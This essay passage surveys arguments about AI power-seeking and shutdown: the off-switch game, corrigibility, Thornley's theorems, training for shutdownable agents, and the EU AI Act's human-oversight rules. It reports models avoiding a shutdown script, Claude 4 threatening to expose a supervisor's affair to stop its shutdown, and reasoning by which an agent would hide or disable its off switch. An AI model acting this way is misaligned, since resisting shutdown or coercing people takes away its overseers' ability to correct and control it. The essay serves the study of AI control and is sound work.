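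In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents with different goals would seek power. He thinks the claim is often of little use for prediction, because it may be impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

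Tarsney's result makes Bostrom's claim about convergence depend heavily on his claim about decisive advantage. If taking control were quick and nearly certain to succeed, the usual reasons for not trying would be weaker. Gallow would object that this assumes something about Sia's desires, since a drawback is only something she doesn't want. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow added that two biases have opposite effects, because many plans involve seeking power but those plans tend to be less predictable than others. He couldn't say which bias would be stronger.

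If Gallow is right, Bostrom has shown that a superintelligence might well protect its goals, but not that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building one. To find out how worried to be, people would have to study whether real AI systems acquire goals and, if so, which ones.

### How fast could one system get ahead?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that it would then race far ahead by improving itself, as it would probably have to do for one system to gain a decisive advantage. He concentrates on a formula from Bostrom's book:

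rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort applied to improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how much effort each further improvement takes. If the system does its own design work, optimisation power increases with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, and if improvements become easier as the system gets smarter, it grows faster still. In the model that Thorstad takes from the book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it offsets the added optimisation power and intelligence grows only linearly.

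Thorstad expects recalcitrance to rise, because researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on them. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole will never run more than ten times faster. Exponential growth can also stop. Under one famous model from 1960, the human population would have become infinite by 2026.

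Thorstad also noted that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting, and he challenged his opponents to name a measure related to intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks AI models can complete. METR estimated in "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. But companies were also spending heavily on AI during those years, so the trend doesn't show that AI could keep up such growth by improving itself.

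If Thorstad is right, no single system is likely to far surpass all the others, and people would have more time to notice trouble and respond. That would considerably weaken the case for a sudden catastrophe, but it wouldn't affect orthogonality or convergence. Bostrom's argument also doesn't strictly require a machine a thousand times cleverer than a person. The machine would only have to outwit the people responsible for stopping it, and it might become capable of that through slow growth too.

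### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work Bostrom had drawn on, restated the argument with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. They are much more certain than Bostrom was. They believe everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they want governments to agree internationally to stop anyone from trying.

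In Bostrom's example, the owners of a paperclip factory choose a bad goal for their AI. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly change his argument by claiming that developers of modern AI don't really choose its goal at all, because they train a system until it behaves well and can't read what it has come to want. They compare training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that has little to do with helping anyone. Since it could hide this while it was weak, they believe people would get only one real attempt at making a powerful AI safe.

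This fills a gap in Bostrom's argument by giving a reason to expect that even careful developers would build an AI with the wrong goal. Critics have attacked this part the most. In a review published online in September 2025, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill considered the comparison with evolution weak, because developers can choose what a system learns from, test it and retrain it, and evolution could do none of this on purpose. He also objected that an AI with imperfect goals would not necessarily kill everybody. Gallow had raised a related doubt, that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else.

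In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier criticised the claim that there would be only one attempt. She argued that the claim makes most sense if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly, and that the book does little to show this would happen. Thorstad made the same objection. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from systems that are dangerous enough to be informative but too weak to overpower humans.

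The video-game agent learned the wrong goal in training, but the only consequence was a missed coin. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that nearly all such mistakes would be fatal in a superintelligence, so it depends on convergence and decisive advantage as much as Bostrom's did.

### The open letter of January 2015

Engineers took an interest in Bostrom's book within months. In August 2014, the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, brought AI researchers together with Bostrom and other worried outsiders at a conference in Puerto Rico. It then released an open letter on research priorities for AI.

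The letter was much milder than the book. It described the potential benefits as huge and said that eradicating disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". It therefore called for more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they would do what people want. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Musk, Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

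LeCun also signed the letter. He could sign without accepting Bostrom's argument, because an engineer who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still want machines that follow instructions. This probably helped the letter succeed, whereas a list of Bostrom's premises would have divided the field. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research projects.

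A longer document that accompanied the letter raised Bostrom's concerns more openly. It cited his book and divided the research into several areas, including control, which covered whether people could still fix a system they had built wrongly. It warned that a system pursuing a goal might have an incentive to avoid being shut down, and called for research on designing systems without that incentive.

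## The off-switch game and whether a machine would let people turn it off

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, took up the shutdown problem that the 2015 letter's companion document had raised. He traces it to the way his field defines intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and call it intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve that objective. He thinks this definition works for people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but is a mistake for machines, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly.

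Wiener had given much the same warning in 1960 about the purposes people give machines, but Russell could point to machines already in use. Social media companies typically choose posts with software designed to maximise clicks or something similar. The software can do that by showing people what they like. According to Russell, it can also learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and this may have made some of them more extreme. His source is a magazine article that he co-wrote, so the case is better as an illustration than as a finding. Like Bostrom, he also expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to resist being switched off. His example in 2016 was a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is off.

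In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine can't be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions. Russell finds it strange that most of them still treated the objective as known, even in medicine, where it's impossible to know in advance how a particular patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one.

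But uncertainty about people's wishes changes a machine's choices only if the machine can learn more about those wishes from people's behaviour, such as pressing an off switch. A machine that can never learn more might as well act on the average of the possibilities.

### The game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a human. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

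Suppose a household robot is considering clearing out its owner's garage. Let U be what this would be worth to her. The owner knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the owner its plan and wait. The result is worth U if she allows the plan and 0 if she switches the robot off.

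The robot picks the option with the highest expected value for its owner. This expected value, written E, is the same kind of probability-weighted average that Gallow used for Sia. The robot has no wishes of its own and no fear of being turned off.

An owner who never makes mistakes will allow the plan if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives her either U or 0, whichever is larger, or max(U, 0) for short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as the average of U, and also at least as large as 0:

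E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot thinks the boxes in the garage hold junk with probability 0.8 and family photographs with probability 0.2. Clearing them out is worth +10 if they hold junk and −20 if they hold photographs. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for the owner to decide has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the owner will let the robot clear out junk but will save the photographs.

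This works only because the owner's choice carries information. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike, which a robot should avoid if it can, since lightning strikes whether or not the robot's plans are bad.

### When the owner makes mistakes

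Real owners make mistakes. Suppose that, with probability *e*, the owner gives the wrong answer, either stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 1/3, so the robot gains from asking only if the owner is wrong less than a third of the time. That limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more certain that the boxes hold junk.

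| Probability of junk | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

The surer the machine is of our wishes, the less reason it has to defer to fallible people. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is very sure of our wishes can be wrong about them, and it would still have little reason to defer.

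An owner who is as likely to make a huge mistake as a trivial one is a rather harsh assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting looks better when the robot is unsure and the human's decision responds to the plan's value, and worse when the robot has a strong opinion and expects her to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

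Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its owner wants doesn't know what to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Asking can also burden the owner, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes this burden in its model. If each interruption reduced the garage owner's payoff by 5, waiting would be worth 3 and the robot should act without asking. Deference loses the most value in complicated work, which people who hope for a great deal from AI want it to handle without constant interruptions.

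The owner in the game also knows more than real owners do. If the robot has opened the boxes and found junk, but the owner hasn't looked, she may stop a plan that would have been good for her. Her decision is reasonable given her evidence, but to the robot it might as well be a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the two players have different information. The waterworks engineer who knows the network mostly from her agent's summaries would be in this position all the time.

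### Corrigibility

Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-authors had already described the behaviour they wanted in *Corrigibility* (2015), and they asked for more than a machine that waits for permission. A corrigible AI system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they wanted such a system to do four things:

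- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- make no attempt to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if these break
- preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to prevent every attempt to fire him, perhaps through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. A company can tolerate an employee who ignores criticism as long as it can fire him.

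Soares and his co-authors tried to make an agent indifferent to being switched off by adjusting its goal. Roughly, if an agent expects to earn 10 points by carrying on, its designers also give it 10 points for shutting down. But an indifferent agent has no reason to protect or repair its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that, at best, this method makes an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The two rewards must also match, because an agent offered 9 points has a reason to resist shutdown, and one offered 11 has a reason to get itself shut down.

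The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to protect its switch, which is an improvement, but that reason depends entirely on what the robot believes about its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged one way the reason could disappear. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the owner's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U that way, and then decide for itself what to do. Corrigibility was supposed to hold even when the designers had got the machine's goals or beliefs wrong, since that is when people most need the switch.

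### Mistakes in what the machine believes

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that programming errors could remove a machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine tries to satisfy preferences that it has to learn from a human. It has a reason to follow a shutdown command as long as it can learn something from the command about which actions are valuable. Carey constructed cases in which the machine can't do so because its model of what could be valuable contains a mistake.

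Suppose the garage robot's programmer listed everything an owner might care about, such as floor space, tidiness and resale value, but forgot sentimental value. The robot then assigns zero probability to the −20 result. When the owner rushes in and presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified, though he also found difficulties with simple ways of guaranteeing obedience.

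The philosopher Sven Neth challenges the game's assumptions about rationality in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). The proof that waiting is never worse closely resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that free information can't be expected to make a decision worse. Neth points out that the theorem holds only for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly.

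There are reasons to doubt both conditions. People might want a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine can have a reason to avoid information, because it might be misleading. A real machine could also at best approximate the rules of probability when revising its beliefs, because following them exactly takes too much computation. A machine that takes this limit into account may sometimes rationally turn down free information, and then it has no reason to consult its owner.

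Neth's other objection is that a machine may not be certain of learning what people really want. In his example, an assistant called Rob thinks that a hotel booking would be worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, compared with 40.5 for asking first. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer will be misleading, Rob should book without asking. The calculation is the same as for the garage, but Neth considers more than carelessness as a source of error. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, even to herself. Rob could also hear her answer and then ignore it.

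Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice when her answer is probably wrong, if Rob started with sensible beliefs about her. But Russell proposed making machines uncertain about human preferences because people can't specify those preferences correctly, and people may be no better at specifying a machine's starting beliefs about them. Neth concludes that a proof of safety needs strong assumptions that real machines may not meet, while weaker assumptions fit more machines but prove little. He allows that a machine might still defer nearly always, but he worries that one exception could have permanent effects, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange.

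Neth's objections count more against the word "provably" than against Russell's broader idea. A machine that asks when it is unsure still seems better than one that never asks, but it's much less clear how to build one. As Neth notes, nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value, so developers can't simply write Russell's three principles into them.

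### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley set aside uncertainty about human wishes and asked what follows if an agent merely has preferences. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict.

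An agent might value finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves its off button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it, so leaving it alone is worth 5. Hiding the button cuts the chance of shutdown to 10% and is worth 9. Pressing the button raises the chance to 90% and is worth 1. The agent will therefore hide the button, even if doing so lowers that value by up to 4. If it preferred being shut down, it would press the button instead.

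Thornley proved this for a wide class of agents, using six assumptions that Thorstad lists and that look fairly innocuous. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. It wants higher chances of things it likes more, and it doesn't mind when chances shift between things it likes equally. It plans by working out what it would choose later. It cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

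An agent of this kind reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between what happens if the button is pressed and what happens if it isn't. A useful agent will often have such a preference. Thornley also found that more patient agents will give up more to interfere with the button, and people who want AI to develop a drug over ten years need a patient agent. Suppose an agent earns one coin a day and values each day's coin at half as much as the previous day's. Its whole future is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 coins, so it would pay at most 2 coins to avoid being shut down today. If it values each day's coin at 99% of the previous day's, its future is worth 100 coins, and it would pay up to 100.

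Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the moment when someone asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to shut down once people ask. A request is also evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad grants that it may be hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but he thinks it is a big step from there to one that would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to.

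The point about evidence restates the off-switch game, so Neth's objections apply to it too. Thorstad's case is stronger when the stakes are very high. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the garage contains something explosive, which would make clearing it out worth −10,000. Acting without asking then has an expected value of about −90. The robot will wait if the owner errs less than about 9% of the time and switch itself off otherwise, and either would be safe. But the robot must have thought of explosives in the first place, so Carey's objection still applies.

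### What current models do

None of these arguments shows how existing AI models behave. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Between 88% and 95% of the time, three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems.

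When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. A model with a strong wish to survive would presumably have been more likely to keep resisting after hearing that reason.

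Thorstad concludes that the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes, because nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept going and one model caused most of the trouble. He seems right that the models were mostly confused about which instruction to follow. But someone who needs to stop a system in an emergency may not have time to explain the procedure and the reasons, so confusion would be a problem too. In another experiment he describes, Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

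### An agent that doesn't mind how long it runs

Thornley's own remedy, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), is to train agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would prefer whichever of two ten-day trajectories had it doing more good work, but it would have no preference between a ten-day trajectory and a twenty-day one.

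An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra £10, but someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law won't decide on that basis. Similarly, Soares's indifferent agent would resist or seek shutdown if its designers got the compensation slightly wrong, but a small bonus shouldn't sway an agent that has no preference. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* explains that such an agent plausibly won't spend resources to change when it is likely to be shut down. It can still work hard at its task, because it prefers doing the task well to doing it badly, however long it runs.

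To produce agents like this, Thornley and colleagues had simple agents collect coins on small grids, where they could press a button to make the game longer. The reward shrank when an agent repeatedly chose games of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the method on more advanced agents and on language models. They also gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which a model could pay to influence when it would be shut down. According to their April abstract, the training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Their LessWrong summary, which covers four language models, instead reports that the share of answers that influenced shutdown was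 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models given a conventional reward. The effect is encouraging because it carried over to an unfamiliar problem, but a model with a 30% chance of interfering with its shutdown is still far from one that doesn't interfere.

Thorstad thinks the remedy sacrifices too much usefulness. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or 100 if it presses a button that makes the game longer. A conventional agent presses the button and collects 100. An agent trained in Thornley's way presses it only half the time and averages about 50, yet it receives the highest possible score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Thorstad compares this to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that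 not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Some of the loss is deliberate, since the proposal is meant to stop agents from trying to prolong their own operation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine missing preferences with Russell's uncertainty, and requires that an agent's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown not depend on each other. But if the proposal is taken literally, an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to look before it crosses a busy road. Russell's robot treats its owner's hand on the switch differently from a bolt of lightning, and Thornley's agent would need a similar way to tell a deliberate shutdown from an accident.

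## The European Union makes human oversight a legal duty, 2017 to 2026

While researchers were studying whether a machine would let people switch it off, European legislators began to require a way to do so. The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, requires that a person be able to overrule or stop AI systems used for decisions that could seriously harm someone, such as whom to hire. A separate part of the act requires companies that develop the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of people losing control of them.

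### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It cites them to show that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines, but doesn't mention that three of the four creations turn on people.

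Most of the resolution deals with more ordinary matters, above all who should pay when a robot causes damage. It predicts that robots and AI will bring savings and better services in transport, medical care, rescue, education and farming, and spare people dangerous jobs such as cleaning up toxic sites. It also mentions the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". A draft of May 2016 also warned that this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation, and perhaps human survival. The final text dropped that warning but still called it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines "at all times".

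An annex applies this principle by advising designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives. It also calls reversibility a necessary condition of control and says robots should be programmed to identify which of their actions they can undo and how. For surgical robots, the resolution reserves both the initial plan and the final decision for a human surgeon. The resolution also warns that someone might endanger a patient's life by switching off a device inside the patient's body.

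In line with Samuel's view of responsibility, the resolution held that it must lie, at least for the time being, with a human and not a robot. But it also asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage.

The European Parliament's own records give different totals for the vote. *Roboty i sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), its press release from the day, gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, and the broadcaster DW reported the same totals for and against. Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The resolution passed comfortably on either count, but it was only a request to the Commission, which had to give reasons if it declined to act. The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021.

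### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits or helping the police and courts. They also include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and of essential services, such as the water supply. The waterworks agent described earlier would probably count as high-risk if the safety of the supply depended on it, whereas a spam filter would not.

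The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. The amount of oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

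According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the text of the law, the person in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
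- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last clause is stricter than Parliament's advice about kill switches because it requires a "safe state". A button that turned off the waterworks agent but also cut off the town's water would probably not meet this requirement.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these settings could do a great deal of harm.

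Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 job applications, and an AI system puts forward 200 and rejects the rest. Under the Act, the chain must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The chain gives this task to a recruiter.

She needs to know, for example, that the developer tested the system mainly on people with unbroken careers (a). She should be able to notice if the system rejects every applicant who has taken two years off to look after a child. She must know that a low score may influence her before she has read the application (b), and whether a score of 72 means a 72% chance of success in the job or a better score than 72% of applicants (c). She must be able to put a rejected applicant back on the list (d) and stop the system halfway through the pile without losing the applications it hasn't scored (e).

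All this gives her the power to intervene but not the time to check every rejection. Checking all 1,800 at two minutes each would take 60 hours, and the chain bought the system to avoid that work, so she will probably check only a sample. She also has a deadline, because a wrongly rejected applicant can get back on the list only until the chain fills the job.

### People often follow the machine, and sometimes ignore it when it is right

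The main objection to Article 14 is that people are bad at the oversight it requires. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people almost exactly the recruiter's task, asking them to choose among candidates for 16 occupations with or without a simulated AI system. When people worked without an AI, or with one that favoured no racial group, they chose candidates from every group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time.

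Some participants were influenced even though they thought the AI's recommendations were poor or unimportant. This suggests that people can follow a machine they distrust, which is a problem for clause (b). But the participants had no career at stake, and the experiment didn't give them the training and authority that the Act requires.

Training didn't solve the problem in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the experts were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a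 hospital would most need an overseer.

People can also rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists predictions from a real AI system. The predictions didn't reliably improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. The researchers concluded that, unless such errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to both together.

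The recruiter's case shows how the two kinds of mistake combine. Suppose the system is wrong about 5% of the 2,000 applicants, or 100 people. The recruiter spots 40 of these errors, but she also overturns 3% of the 1,900 correct decisions, which adds 57 new errors. There are now 117 errors instead of 100. In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors but overturns a share *w* of its correct decisions, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

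*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

With these figures, she must overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, the limit drops to about 0.4%. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a robot that was surer of its owner's wishes had less reason to defer to an owner who made mistakes.

This calculation counts every error equally, which often underrates the overseer. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour of the chain's time, while rejecting a suitable one because of her race is unlawful and may deprive her of a job. A cautious recruiter could therefore increase the number of errors and still do more good than harm.

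### Should the law keep the human overseer?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't do. He also argued that human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame from the people who chose it to the employee who supervises it. In the supermarket, the recruiter would be blamed for a biased rejection that she had two minutes to notice.

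Grumbach, Resta and Torlone argue in *Autonomous Intelligent Systems* that an "illusion of control" might guide governments and regulators, because the internal workings of modern AI systems are almost impossible to understand. They also say that the Act imposes duties on developers but gives the people who use AI no rights they could enforce in court. This overstates the gap somewhat, since the Act lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation.

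Supporters of Article 14 can reply that it treats the overseer as one of several safeguards. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy, so oversight deals with the risks that remain. Clause (b) also shows that the legislators knew about automation bias. Practitioners interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* still expect difficulties. One said that people don't always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how the model reached them. Another, Cornelia Kutterer, suggested learning from the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

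In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under that law that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice. A court could similarly ask whether the recruiter really decided anything.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would also have a chance to review and reject the plan. This could work for a hiring system too. The chain could include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the recruiter caught, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. If she caught only one in ten, the chain couldn't claim that her approval made the system safe. Smaller changes may also help. Wilson and colleagues found that people who first took a test of their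 unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes.

These replies support testing oversight more strongly than they support assuming that it works. They also concern systems whose mistakes a recruiter or doctor could in principle catch. A model that deliberately hid something from its overseer would be a much harder problem, which the Act deals with in its rules for general-purpose models.

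### General-purpose models and the risk of losing control

A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Commission's original proposal had no special rules for such models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT became popular, and made them stricter for models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

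The law's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain it without creating duties, describe the harms legislators had in mind. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed in November 2023. The declaration attributed such problems partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories also expected AI to improve human wellbeing, peace and prosperity. The declaration was not binding, but the EU included its wording in a law that carries fines.

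The law requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it obeys the law.

The Code lists loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory with such a model must examine, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed, so worries that Bostrom raised as a philosopher now appear in a compliance document. The definition is also easier to meet than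 the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the Code, a model that nobody could reliably shut down would count even if engineers could stop it a day later.

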